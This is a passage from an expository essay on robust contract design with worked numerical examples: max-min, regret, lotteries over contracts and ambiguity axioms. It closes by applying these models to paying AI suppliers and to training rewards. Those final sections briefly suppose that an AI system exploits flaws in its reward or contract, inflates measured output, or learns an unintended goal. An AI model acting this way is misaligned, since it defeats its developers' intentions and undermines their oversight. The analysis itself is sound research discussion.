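| 0.15 | 0.24 | 67.6 | 75.8 |
| 0.16 | 0.16 | 84 | 84 |

The known action costs 0.16 per unit. If the principal knows that no other action costs less than this, she can offer the same share as if she knew the whole technology. With a weaker bound of 0.10, her guarantee is still closer to 36, its value with no bound, than to 84, its value with a bound of 0.16. If she relies on a bound of 0.15 that turns out to be false, the share of 0.24 she offers guarantees her only about 26.

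Antić limits how unproductive the agent's actions can be, rather than how little they can cost. In his hidden-action model, the principal is an investor and the agent is an entrepreneur. In his main example, profit is 0, 1/2 or 1, and effort $e$ between 0 and 1 costs the entrepreneur $e^2/2$. Under the known technology, profit is 1/2 with probability $2e/3$ and 1 with probability $e^2/3$. Among contracts that guarantee the investor a return of 1/48, he looks for the one that is best for the entrepreneur when only the known technology is actually available.

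An investor who knew the entrepreneur's technology would take a small payment when profit is 1/2 and nothing when it is 1. This contract motivates the entrepreneur very well, but the investor would lose out if the entrepreneur had a better technology that made high profits more likely. If she thinks he might have any technology at all, the best contract is linear and gives her 25% of profit, so the agent's share is 0.75.

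Now suppose she is sure that the chance of zero profit is at most 5/6. Debt then replaces equity: she takes the first 1/8 of any profit and the entrepreneur keeps the rest. She is paid with probability at least 1/6, so her expected return is at least 1/48. Because he keeps everything above 1/8, his effort under the known technology rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and his expected payoff from 0.0625 to 0.075.

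Without the limit of 5/6, debt could leave the investor with too little. The entrepreneur might have a costless gamble that produces a profit of 1 with a probability of about 8.6% and otherwise nothing. He would value this gamble as much as working under the known technology, but she would expect only about 0.011, roughly half of what she requires. Equity protects her because she shares in the high profit if the gamble succeeds. For limits between these extremes, the best contract can be a mixture of debt and equity.

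The kind of information also matters here. Carroll's cost bound changes the agent's share but leaves the contract linear, while Antić's limit on bad outcomes can remove the reason for using a linear contract.

### Using a prior to choose among cautious contracts

A principal who doesn't fully trust her prior can consider only the contracts with the best guarantee and use the prior to choose among them. In his lecture slides, Pavan presents work by Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026) on a buyer who has her own model of demand and costs but needs a supervisor's approval. The supervisor doubts the model and approves only mechanisms with the highest guarantee. The buyer then picks the approved mechanism with the highest expected payoff under her model. She might also follow this rule without a supervisor because she isn't sure of the model.

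In this procurement problem, the supplier's cost is private, but the buyer can see and pay for the quantity delivered, so there is no hidden action. Suppose that $q$ units are worth $10q - q^2/2$ to the buyer, and that the supplier's cost per unit is 2, 4 or 6 with equal probability. A supplier with a unit cost of 6 can create a surplus of at most 8, by delivering 4 units, so no mechanism can guarantee the buyer more than 8. The table shows what she earns from four different offers if the supplier breaks ties in her favor.

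| Offer to the supplier | Cost 2 | Cost 4 | Cost 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 for 4 units | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 for 4 units, or 24 for 8 | 24 | 16 | 0 | 13.3 |
| 24 for 4 units, or 32 for 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 10.7 |
| 24 for 4 units, 32 for 6, or 36 for 8 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Three of the contracts share the best guarantee, including the single offer of 24 for 4 units. The Bayesian choice, 16 for 4 units or 24 for 8, excludes the most expensive supplier so that the cheaper ones can't demand high prices, but it guarantees the buyer nothing. If she uses her prior only to choose among the contracts with the best guarantee, she offers 24 for 4 units or 32 for 8. Her average payoff is then 10.7, halfway between the payoffs from the single offer and the Bayesian choice.

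Mishra, Patil and Pavan prove that when only costs are uncertain, the buyer following this rule always orders what the Bayesian would order, but never less than the quantity that would be efficient for the most expensive supplier. When she is also unsure of demand, she may have to order less from suppliers with intermediate costs, because large orders would be a mistake if demand turned out to be low.

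The last row in the table comes from a different way of breaking ties. In Kambhampati's approach, which *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) develops, the buyer has an ordered list of beliefs and consults each one only if the earlier ones leave her indifferent. The first belief must concentrate on the cases that are worst for the mechanism she chooses. Here she would treat a cost of 6 as infinitely more likely than 4, and 4 as infinitely more likely than 2. She therefore maximizes her payoff at a cost of 6 first, then at 4, and then at 2.

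According to Pavan's summary, Kambhampati proves two results for this procurement problem with finitely many costs. If every cost appears somewhere in the list, the mechanisms that can be optimal are exactly the undominated ones that pass the basic worst-case test. This rules out the single offer of 24 for 4 units. If worse cases must also come before better ones throughout the list, the buyer orders the efficient quantity from every supplier, here 8, 6 and 4 units, and pays no more than she must. Being cautious, she no longer distorts orders to save money, because the savings would come only in the cases that were already best for her.

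The two approaches differ in how they choose among the contracts that meet the guarantee. Mishra, Patil and Pavan would choose the one the buyer expects to perform best, while Kambhampati would choose the one that performs best in the next worst case. A buyer with a usable prior has little reason to ignore it here, because the guarantee already protects her if the prior is wrong.

The tie-breaking prior also works in the running example, where the action is hidden. A contract guarantees the principal 36 only if it pays exactly 40 for an output of 100 and never more than 40% of output. The agent will use the breakthrough only if he is paid at least 136 for an output of 500, which leaves him 136 − 112 = 24, the same as the known action. The principal can therefore pay 40% of the first 100 of output and 24% of anything above that. She then earns 60 in T1, 60 in T2 and 364 in T3, and no other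 contract that guarantees 36 earns more in any of the three.

| Prior on T1, T2, T3 | Share of 0.40 | 40%, then 24% above 100 | Best linear contract for the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.14, 0.01) | 62.4 | 63.0 | 78.1 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 108.0 | 120.8 | 129.2 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 84.0 | 90.4 | 95.2 |

The new contract recovers more than half of the 0.40 share's loss under the last two priors, but almost none of it under the first. The loss under the first prior comes from overpaying for the known action, and every contract with the full guarantee has to pay 40 for that action.

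The 24% rate is only just high enough to make the agent use the breakthrough. If the breakthrough costs 113 instead of 112, the agent doesn't use it and the principal earns 60 instead of 364, though she keeps her guarantee. Noise is a bigger problem because it lowers the guarantee. If the known action produces 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the agent's expected pay under the new contract falls from 40 to 38.4 and the guarantee falls to 33.6. The 0.40 share still guarantees 36, so a strict supervisor, who accepts only the best guarantee, would make her use it. Pavan's slides allow for a more lenient supervisor who accepts any mechanism with at least a certain fraction of the best guarantee. This supervisor would accept the new contract if that fraction were 90%.

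It would also accept any linear contract with a share between about 0.30 and 0.54. Among these shares, the principal would choose 0.32 under all three priors in the table. A lenient standard seems more sensible than a strict one because the last few units of guarantee are worth so little.

### Doing well by several criteria at once

A principal without a prior can look for a compromise between the prior-free criteria. Anunrojwong and colleagues do this for a seller who must set a price, again without hidden action. They use a target score for how close a pricing rule must come to the best possible performance on the guarantee, maximum regret and competitive ratio together. A linear program can check whether any rule meets a given target, and the researchers raise the target until none does.

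The compromise can bring large gains when the seller knows little. If she knows only an upper limit and the median of buyers' values, the max-min rule can score as low as 34% on one of the other criteria, the competitive-ratio rule as low as 41%, and the minimax-regret rule as low as zero. The compromise always scores at least 61%. If she knows the mean and variance instead of the median, the compromise scores at least 86%.

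The next table gives the same calculation for linear contracts when the agent may have any technology with a mean output of up to 500. It uses the earlier formulas for guarantee, regret and competitive ratio.

| Agent's share | Guarantee | Largest regret | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (max-min) | 100% | 88% | 74% |
| 0.46 (minimax regret) | 97% | 100% | 81% |
| 0.54 (compromise) | 90% | 87% | 87% |
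| 0.84 (competitive ratio) | 36% | 55% | 100% |

A share of 0.54 scores at least about 87% on every criterion. But it earns the principal only 46 in T1, less than the max-min share does, because under the regret and ratio criteria she has to guard against breakthroughs as well as shortcuts. When the list contained only T1, T2 and T3, the compromise among linear contracts was 0.32. If she objects to the 0.40 share because it pays too much to guard against technologies the agent is unlikely to have, combining the criteria won't help until she has shortened the list of technologies.

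## Whether the unknown technology acts as an opponent

A share of 0.40 guarantees the principal 36, and Carroll proved that no other single contract guarantees more. But she could also draw a contract at random, show the agent the result, and let him choose his action. The guarantee of a random contract depends on whether Nature picks the technology before or after the draw. The order makes no difference for a single contract, so applying the max-min criterion has not required specifying it until now.

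### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa raised the issue in 1961, in reply to Ellsberg. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, restates the argument with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A bettor wins 1 if she names the color of the ball drawn, and many people prefer to bet on the urn with known contents. Raiffa's advice was to toss a fair coin and bet on red from the unknown urn if it lands heads, and on black if it lands tails. Whichever color is drawn, she has an even chance of having named it, the same chance she has with the known urn.

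Saito replies that it is equally natural to consider the bettor's position after the coin has landed, when she holds a bet on a single color from the unknown urn and is as unsure of the odds as before. This view makes more sense if she thinks the color of the ball is settled only after the toss.

### A lottery over two shares

Suppose the principal in the running example offers a share of 0.30 with probability 0.72 and a share of 0.40 with probability 0.28. She again allows for every technology that contains the known action.

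Nature needs at most one new action for each share. Let the agent produce a mean output of $e_1$ at cost $c_1$ when his share is 0.30, and $e_2$ at cost $c_2$ when it is 0.40. If Nature has to choose before the draw, it minimizes

$$0.72 \times 0.7\,e_1 + 0.28 \times 0.6\,e_2 = 0.504\,e_1 + 0.168\,e_2.$$

The agent must like each action at least as much as the known one, which brings him 14 at the lower share and 24 at the higher. He must also have no wish to swap the two new actions, because he has both of them whichever share comes up. The guarantee follows from two of these constraints:

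$$0.4\,e_2 - c_2 \ge 24, \qquad 0.3\,e_1 - c_1 \ge 0.3\,e_2 - c_2.$$

Because $c_1$ is not negative, adding them gives $0.3\,e_1 + 0.1\,e_2 \ge 24$. The principal's expected payoff is 1.68 times the left side, so it is at least 40.3. Nature can limit her to this figure with a costless action that produces just over 60, which the agent takes at both shares.

If Nature sees the draw, it can give the agent a different technology for each share, and the constraint against swapping disappears. An agent with a share of 0.30 then has a costless action that produces just over 46.7, and an agent with a share of 0.40 has one that produces just over 60. The guarantee is

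$$0.504 \times 46.7 + 0.168 \times 60 = 33.6,$$

which is simply the average of the two shares' separate guarantees, 32.7 and 36.

The lottery helps in the first case because no single technology is worst for both shares. An agent who can produce 60 at no cost won't choose the action that produces 46.7, even when his share is only 0.30. His output therefore stays at 60, and the principal usually pays less for it.

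Kambhampati proves in general that if the best single contract pays a positive share, the principal can always improve on it by tossing a fair coin between that share and a slightly smaller one. In the example, an even chance of a 0.30 or 0.40 share guarantees 39. The result extends to risk-averse agents, but it depends on limited liability. Without it, the principal could sell the project for 84, and no lottery can guarantee more.

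The agent has to see the result of the lottery before he acts. If he knew only the odds, he would treat the lottery as a fixed share of 0.328, its average, and that share guarantees only 34.4.

### The best lottery

Kambhampati and colleagues find the best random contract of any kind. They first show that the principal can replace each contract in a lottery over finitely many contracts with a linear one, keep the probabilities, and do at least as well. For a single contract, the proof raised each payment until it lay on a straight line. This is harder with several contracts, because raising the pay in one can change which actions Nature can use against the others. They show that these dependencies need never form a cycle, so the principal can straighten the contracts one at a time, starting with one that doesn't depend on the rest.

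It remains to choose the probabilities. The best lottery spreads the share over a range from zero to some upper limit $\bar\alpha$, and the probability that the share is at most $\alpha$ is

$$G(\alpha) = \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-\bar\alpha)}.$$

This makes the density proportional to $1/(1-\alpha)$, which cancels the fraction $1-\alpha$ of output that the principal keeps. Her expected payoff is then the area under the agent's output, taken as a function of his share, divided by $-\ln(1-\bar\alpha)$. The agent's own payoff rises with his share at a rate equal to his output, so the same area is what he would earn at the top share. Extra actions can't reduce that, and therefore

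$$\text{guarantee} = \frac{U_0(\bar\alpha)}{-\ln(1-\bar\alpha)},$$

where $U_0(\bar\alpha)$ is the agent's payoff from the known technology at the top share. The principal picks the limit that makes this as large as possible. In the running example she maximizes $(100\bar\alpha - 16)/(-\ln(1-\bar\alpha))$, which gives a limit of about 0.51 and a guarantee of 49.1.

The table compares this lottery with the simpler options.

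| | Share of 0.40 | 0.30 or 0.40 | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee if Nature moves before the draw | 36 | 40.3 | **49.1** |
| Guarantee if Nature sees the draw | **36** | 33.6 | 23.0 |
| Expected payoff in T1 | 60 | 67.2 | 49.1 |
| Expected payoff in T2 | 60 | 42 | 49.1 |
| Expected payoff in T3 | 300 | 336 | 200 |

The best lottery raises the guarantee by more than a third, but it earns less than the fixed 0.40 share in all three original technologies. In about a quarter of draws, the agent's share is below 0.16, too little to cover the cost of the known action. The lottery earns more than the fixed share when the agent has a costless action that produces more than 60, because it pays the agent only 28% of output on average.

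The lottery's relative gain is larger when the known action costs more. If it cost 81 instead of 16, the best single contract would guarantee the principal 1 and the best lottery would guarantee 4.7. Kambhampati and colleagues prove that the ratio of the lottery's guarantee to the single contract's grows without limit as the cost approaches the value of the output.

A lottery over contracts can benefit the agent too. In the earlier example, the best single contract relied on the free action and paid him nothing. The best lottery gives him a share of up to 0.62, and the larger shares give him a reason to take the costly action, which raises the principal's guarantee from 1.25 to 1.53.

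### A worst case that looks ordinary

Unlike the 0.40 share, the best lottery comes with the kind of environment that Brooks and Du look for. Kambhampati and colleagues construct a technology in which no contract earns more than the lottery's guarantee. In the running example, with $v = 49.1$, the agent can produce any mean output $e$ between $v$ and 100 at a cost of

$$c(e) = e - v - v\ln(e/v).$$

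The agent can produce 49 at no cost, 60 at a cost of 1.1, 80 at a cost of 7, and, with the known action, 100 at a cost of 16. Given a share of $\alpha$, he chooses an output of $v/(1-\alpha)$, so the principal keeps $v$ for any share up to 0.51. She can't do better by offering a menu, even if she randomizes over menus.

An agent who gets half the job done without trying and finds each further unit harder is much more plausible than one with a single shortcut just productive enough to spoil a 40% share. So if lotteries are available, the objection that the worst case is far-fetched is somewhat weaker.

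### Whether the draw can affect the technology

Kambhampati and colleagues justify the higher guarantee by arguing that if the uncertainty concerns a physical process, such as which agent the principal gets or which production methods are feasible, then a lottery she resolves just before presenting the contract should not affect that process. They add that this position is standard in computer science and implicit in most recent work on robust mechanism design, for example where it recommends random prices.

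As a causal claim, this is hard to dispute for an agent who already has his technology when the principal makes the draw. His choice of action will depend on the result, but the model already allows for that. The argument also covers an agent who responds to a large share by looking for a new shortcut, because "find the shortcut and use it" was already an action open to him, with the effort of searching included in its cost.

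The argument is weaker if the principal announces the share she has drawn before taking applications. A share of 0.30 may attract different people from a share of 0.40, and she may have no idea how they differ. At worst, applicants at 0.30 can produce 46.7 for free and applicants at 0.40 can produce 60, which leaves her with an average of 33.6. She can avoid this by hiring first and drawing the share afterward.

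A principal who accepts the argument may still object that 40.3 is an average over draws. If the agent can produce 50 for free, the principal gets 35 when the share is 0.30 and 60 when it is 0.40. This variation matters less to a principal with many agents. Kambhampati and colleagues mention that one can read the lottery as describing a population. A firm with a hundred agents who share one technology could offer 72 of them a share of 0.30 and the rest 0.40. It would then be guaranteed an average of at least 40.3 per agent.

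Lotteries can also help a principal who minimizes her largest regret. With only T1, T2 and T3 possible, randomizing the share doesn't raise the worst-case guarantee, since no share earns more than 68 in T2. But offering a share of 0.24 with probability 4/7 and 0.32 with probability 3/7 cuts her largest expected regret from 30 to about 17, if the technology doesn't depend on the draw. A Bayesian never needs a lottery, because its expected payoff is an average of its contracts' expected payoffs and so can't exceed the best of them.

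### Axioms for both attitudes

The framework of Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't settle whether the unknown technology acts as an opponent. *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* (Monet and Vergopoulos, 2023) notes that in this framework the uncertain state resolves first and the randomizing device second. That order matters to someone averse to ambiguity, though not to someone with a single prior.

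Saito's axioms allow for either attitude and for anything in between. A person can toss a coin in her head, where nobody can observe it, so he studies how she ranks sets of options from which she will later choose. He keeps versions of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms and adds two:

- *Certainty strategic rationality*: if a sure payoff is at least as good as having the choice between $f$ and $g$, then adding $f$ and $g$ to the sure payoff gains her nothing.
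- *Dominance*: she prefers one set to another if, for every lottery over the second, the first allows a lottery that is at least as good whether or not randomizing removes ambiguity.

These axioms hold exactly when she values a lottery at a weighted average. In the principal's terms, with every technology allowed, this is

$$\delta \times (\text{guarantee if Nature moves first}) + (1-\delta) \times (\text{guarantee if Nature sees the draw}),$$

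and she values a set of contracts by the best lottery over it. The weight $\delta$, between 0 and 1, represents her belief that randomizing removes ambiguity. It equals 1 if she gains nothing from having mixtures added to the set, since she can produce them herself with a coin. It equals 0 if adding worse options to a set never makes it more attractive. Saito considers both extremes rather strong and suggests that most people lie between them.

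The weight $\delta$ can in principle be measured. Suppose a bettor thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the experimenter assigns her a color, she will give up 0.2 of her expected winnings to bet on the known urn instead. If she may pick the color herself, she will give up only $0.2(1-\delta)$, so with $\delta = 1$ she behaves as though ambiguity didn't bother her. Saito points out that Ellsberg's questions did not let people choose both the urn and the color, so they could not use Raiffa's coin. The principal does not face this restriction because she can offer any contract she likes.

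She does better with the lottery over 0.30 and 0.40 than with the fixed share if $\delta$ is above 0.36, and better with the best lottery than with the fixed share if $\delta$ is above about one half. The threshold is much lower when the two shares are closer together, because narrowing the gap shrinks the possible loss much faster than the possible gain. For example, an even chance of 0.39 or 0.40 guarantees 36.3 if Nature moves first and 35.99 if it sees the draw, so it beats the fixed share once $\delta$ exceeds about 4%. A principal with any confidence that the technology does not depend on her draw should therefore randomize a little, though the gain from doing so is small.

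Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, divide Nature's move in two. Before the person acts, Nature picks a scenario, which is a set of priors, and after she acts it picks a prior from that set. If the principal draws contract $w$ with probability $P(w)$, she values the lottery at

$$\min_{M} \sum_w P(w) \min_{p \in M} E_p[V(w, A)],$$

where $M$ runs over the scenarios. If each scenario makes one technology certain, Nature has moved entirely before the draw and the lottery is worth 40.3. If there is a single scenario that contains every prior, Nature moves entirely afterward and it is worth 33.6. In between, the principal might think that the worker's skills are already settled, while the tools he will have are not.

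The crucial axiom concerns lotteries whose outcome a person learns before the uncertainty is resolved. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, state it as an attraction to randomizing: if $P$ is at least as good as $Q$, then a lottery between them is at least as good as $Q$. They study the opposite axiom, under which $P$ is at least as good as any such lottery. Their example is a person who can bet on the temperature in Athens or in Beijing and knows little about either city. If she tosses a coin to choose between the bets, she ends up with an ambiguous bet either way and has to consider both cities instead of one. When this axiom replaces the original and the others are kept, the minimum over sets of priors becomes a maximum, in which she chooses how precisely to think about the odds and precision takes mental effort.

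Evidence on what people do is mixed. Experimenters often ask subjects for several choices and pay out on one at random, which gives them the kind of hedge Raiffa described. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon (2022) reports that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated all their choices as a single problem, while the other half treated each choice separately.

### Standing by the draw

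Akita and Nakamura object that preferring to randomize can lead to dynamic inconsistency, since a person may prefer a lottery over two options to a third option that she likes better than either. The principal's lottery over 0.30 and 0.40 is close to such a case. Before the draw, it beats the fixed share, but 72% of the time it leaves her with a share of 0.30, which guarantees only 32.7 on its own. If she then redoes the worst-case calculation, she will want to replace the contract with one that offers 0.40. Saito lists the need for commitment among the weaknesses of Raiffa's argument.

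Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the principal doesn't need to commit herself to the best lottery. Against the technology in which the agent's costs rise smoothly, every share in the lottery earns her the same 49.1, so she has no reason to draw again. This reasoning holds if she continues to believe that she faces that technology. But if she draws a share of 0.10 and then asks again what the agent might be able to do, she will find that this share guarantees her nothing. To keep to the draw, she would have to bind herself in advance, for example by letting a third party make the draw and issue the contract.

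### Hostile, responsive or merely unknown

Describing Nature as an opponent conflates three claims: that someone wants the principal to do badly, that the technology depends on the contract she writes, and that she wants a guaranteed payoff. Different results depend on different claims.

| Result | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A share of 0.40 earns at least 36 | Only that the agent has the known action |
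| Nothing she can offer guarantees more than 36 | The technology may depend on the draw, or she can't randomize |
| The best lottery earns at least 49.1 on average | The technology doesn't depend on the draw |
| She has no reason to draw again | She believes she faces the worst technology for the lottery |
| She should expect about 36 from a share of 0.40 | Somebody who knows the share picks the technology to hurt her |

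The guarantee of 36 is an inequality that holds for each technology separately, so it holds even if the technology came about by accident. A principal who only wants a lower bound on her payoff can use it without believing that an opponent chooses the technology.

The case for lotteries depends on whether anything about the technology can vary with the result of the draw, and again not on Nature's motives. An enemy who knows the odds of the best lottery but not the result can't push the principal's average below 49.1. The job applicants in the earlier example meant her no harm, but they held her to 33.6 because the share she had drawn affected who applied.

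Whether the technology is hostile matters when the principal asks what she is likely to earn. The free action that hurts her most has an output of just over 60 when the agent's share is 0.40, but just over 55.6 when it is 0.36. An opponent who had read the contract would choose the most damaging output, but a technology that arose without regard to the contract has no particular tendency to produce it. Under the earlier prior, which spreads the output of a free action evenly from 0 to 200, a share of 0.40 earns the principal less than 40 only if that output falls between 60 and 66.7, which has a probability of about 3%.

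## Choosing a criterion for AI systems with unknown capabilities

The contract model can apply to AI in two ways. A customer can pay an AI company based on results, which makes the company an agent in the ordinary sense. Or a developer can treat the training reward as a contract with the AI system itself. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2018) draws this second analogy, comparing a reward function that omits something the designer cares about to a contract that doesn't cover everything that could happen.

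Dütting and colleagues write that researchers are only beginning to address contracts for AI agents. They expect difficulties because such agents have huge, changing sets of actions and may not satisfy the usual assumptions about rationality. Arguments for choosing one criterion over another when paying an AI supplier are therefore mostly inferred from models of agents in general.

### Paying a supplier by results

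*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) treats the user of an AI service as the principal, the company that provides the model as the agent, and the company's choice of which model does the work as the hidden action.

The running example fits this case well. The known action is running a model the customer has already tried, which produces 100 and costs the supplier 16 in computing. The shortcut in T2 is running a much smaller model that costs almost nothing and produces 50. The breakthrough in T3 might be running many copies of a strong model for a long time.

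If the customer can easily check which model the supplier ran, there is no hidden action and she can simply pay for the right model. If she can't, the paper's contracts require her to know how the work's quality scores are distributed, and they assume that these distributions stay fixed while the contract runs. For customers who know less, the paper points to robust contracts that require knowing only average outputs.

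Limited liability is the assumption that fits suppliers least well. A large AI company could easily afford to pay a customer 84 for the right to run her project and keep the output. If it agreed to that, she would not need a robust contract. The assumption holds only because suppliers rarely sign such terms.

### Treating the training reward as a contract

Less of the model carries over to training.

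| Assumption | Supplier paid by results | System trained on a reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may have actions the principal doesn't know about | Holds | Holds |
| Pay comes out of the principal's output | Holds | Fails, since reward costs the developer nothing |
| The agent bears a cost | Holds | Holds only if training penalizes effort, such as long answers |
| Pay is never negative | Depends on the terms | Fails |
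| The agent takes the action that pays it best | Roughly holds | Holds only as far as training succeeds |

The share of 0.40 was a compromise between motivating the agent and keeping some of the output. A developer doesn't have to make this compromise, because she can reward a system with the full value of its output and still keep all of it. The formula $\sqrt{c/E}$ therefore doesn't apply to training. The reason for making pay proportional to output still applies, however, since a system with many unknown actions will find any case where the reward exceeds the value of the work.

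The last row of the table matters most, because a trained system may have learned to pursue something other than its reward, and the criteria differ in how well they prevent this.

### Worst-case design without an opponent

A customer who pays for an AI system's work has reason to consider the worst case, even though no real opponent chose the system's capabilities to hurt her. The system chooses among its actions according to its own payoff, and the more actions it has, the more likely it is that one of them lets it exploit a flaw in the contract.

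The earlier contract pays the agent a bonus of about 229 for an output of 200. If the agent later finds a way to produce 200 every time at no cost, the principal loses about 29. Under a contract that pays the agent a 0.40 share of output, the same discovery gives the agent 80 and the principal 120.

Linear contracts have this advantage in general. Let $U_A(\alpha)$ be the most the agent can get from its true technology $A$ with a share of $\alpha$. The argument that established the guarantee also gives

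$$V(\alpha, A) \;\ge\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,U_A(\alpha) \;\ge\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,U_0(\alpha).$$

New actions can't lower $U_A(\alpha)$, so they never lower the principal's floor, and they raise it whenever they make the agent better off. Her payoff can still drop when the agent gains an action, but not below the floor. At a share of 0.40, the agent gets 24 in T1 and T2, so the floor is 36. In T3 the agent gets 200 − 112 = 88 from the breakthrough, so the floor is 132, though the principal earns 300.

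Other contracts have a weaker link between the two payoffs, or none. A bonus of 40 for any output of at least 100 also leaves the principal at least 1.5 times the agent's payoff. But the agent can never get more than 40, so the principal's floor can't exceed 60, however capable the agent becomes. The bonus of 229 provides no positive floor. Neither does the usual per-token pricing, because a supplier can sell more tokens without producing anything of value. The floor covers only output as the principal measures it, so it doesn't protect her if the system inflates the measurement or does unmeasured damage.

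The argument also requires the agent to choose well. If the agent's share is 0.40 and it falls 4 short of the best it could get from the known technology, the principal's floor drops by 6, to 30. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), which cites human-AI cooperation as a motivation, studies an agent that acts on a mistaken model of its environment. A principal who overlooks the mistake may offer a contract that the agent rejects. The paper proposes a Bayesian remedy, in which the principal starts with a finite list of models the agent might be using and learns which one fits.

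The floor of 36 is a poor forecast of what the principal will earn, however. Suppose the agent has some unknown free actions, and the output of each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, independently of the others. At a share of 0.40, the principal's expected payoff is about 55 with one such action. It falls to 52 with three or four, rises back to 55 with ten, and reaches 59 with a hundred. Having more free actions to choose from doesn't push her payoff toward the floor, because under a linear contract the agent prefers one free action to another only if it produces more.

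### What capability trends can tell a Bayesian

The argument for using a prior is that AI capabilities follow measurable trends. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

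A principal can build a prior from such data. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40. The next major model reached about 12 hours within weeks, and the forecaster decided the prediction had been too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median, although the newer tasks make the comparison inexact.

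The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

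The pace can also change. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold over a one-year contract, but at the average pace from 2019 through 2025 they would grow less than fourfold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

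A more basic difficulty is that a time horizon measures which tasks a system can complete, while a contract depends on the output and cost of everything the system might do instead. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In the November tests, METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A customer who wants judgment rather than code should therefore be careful about basing her prior on the trend.

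In the running example, the trend gives evidence about the breakthrough in T3 but little about the shortcut in T2. Under her first prior, the principal would raise the share from 0.16 to 0.24 once the probability of the breakthrough rose from 1% to about 2.5%. Suppose, for illustration, that this probability doubles whenever the time horizon does. She would then need to change the contract in less than five months at the recent pace, or in about eight months at the older one. She couldn't learn of the breakthrough from her own records, because an agent that has it doesn't use it for a share of 0.16.

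### The cost of missing a breakthrough

Rapid progress is also the main reason to consider regret. At a share of 0.16, the agent doesn't use the breakthrough in T3. The max-min share of 0.40 gets the agent to use it, but may not be enough for a more expensive one. If the breakthrough cost 180 instead of 112, the agent would choose the known action at a share of 0.40, because it would yield the agent 24 and the breakthrough only 20. The principal would then earn 60, instead of the 295 she would have earned at a share of 0.41.

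A principal who minimizes her largest regret, and thinks no action can produce more than 500, offers the agent a share of 0.46. The agent then uses any breakthrough that produces 500 and costs up to 200. Raising the limit on output hardly changes the share here, since the share never rises above one half. The principal therefore doesn't need a precise limit, which may be hard to set for a technology that is improving so quickly.

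The regret criterion gives a much stronger reason to avoid low shares than to prefer 0.46 to 0.40. With a limit of 500, the largest regret is 420 at a share of 0.16, 264 at 0.40 and 232 at 0.46. Since Savage trusted the criterion only where such differences are large, a principal who fears missing a breakthrough should rule out 0.16 but can reasonably stay at 0.40.

### Regret in training

The clearest direct comparison of the criteria for AI is in a paper on training, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study systems that learn a goal that resembles the intended one in training but differs from it later. In their example, a mouse should find the cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead.

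Standard training aims to maximize the average return over a fixed set of situations, which is the Bayesian criterion with the training distribution as the prior. In practice, it stops at a policy that is only close to the best. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, reaching the cheese gives a return of 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes. If training can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the highest possible average, it may produce a mouse that always goes to the corner, because that policy falls short by only 0.01. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes the mouse meets later, the same policy falls short by 0.90.

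Training for minimax regret instead focuses on situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within 0.02 of the best by this criterion is also within 0.02 of the best possible average in every mixture of the situations covered. The corner policy fails this test because its regret is 1 whenever the cheese is not in the corner. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which situation it is in, and they give a slightly weaker bound for policies that can't.

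They also show that maximizing the lowest expected return can fail when some situations offer little return under any policy. For example, if one maze has no reachable cheese, every policy has a worst case of zero, so max-min can't distinguish a mouse that looks for cheese from one that goes to the corner. Guo and Shmaya rejected max-min for their regulator for the same reason.

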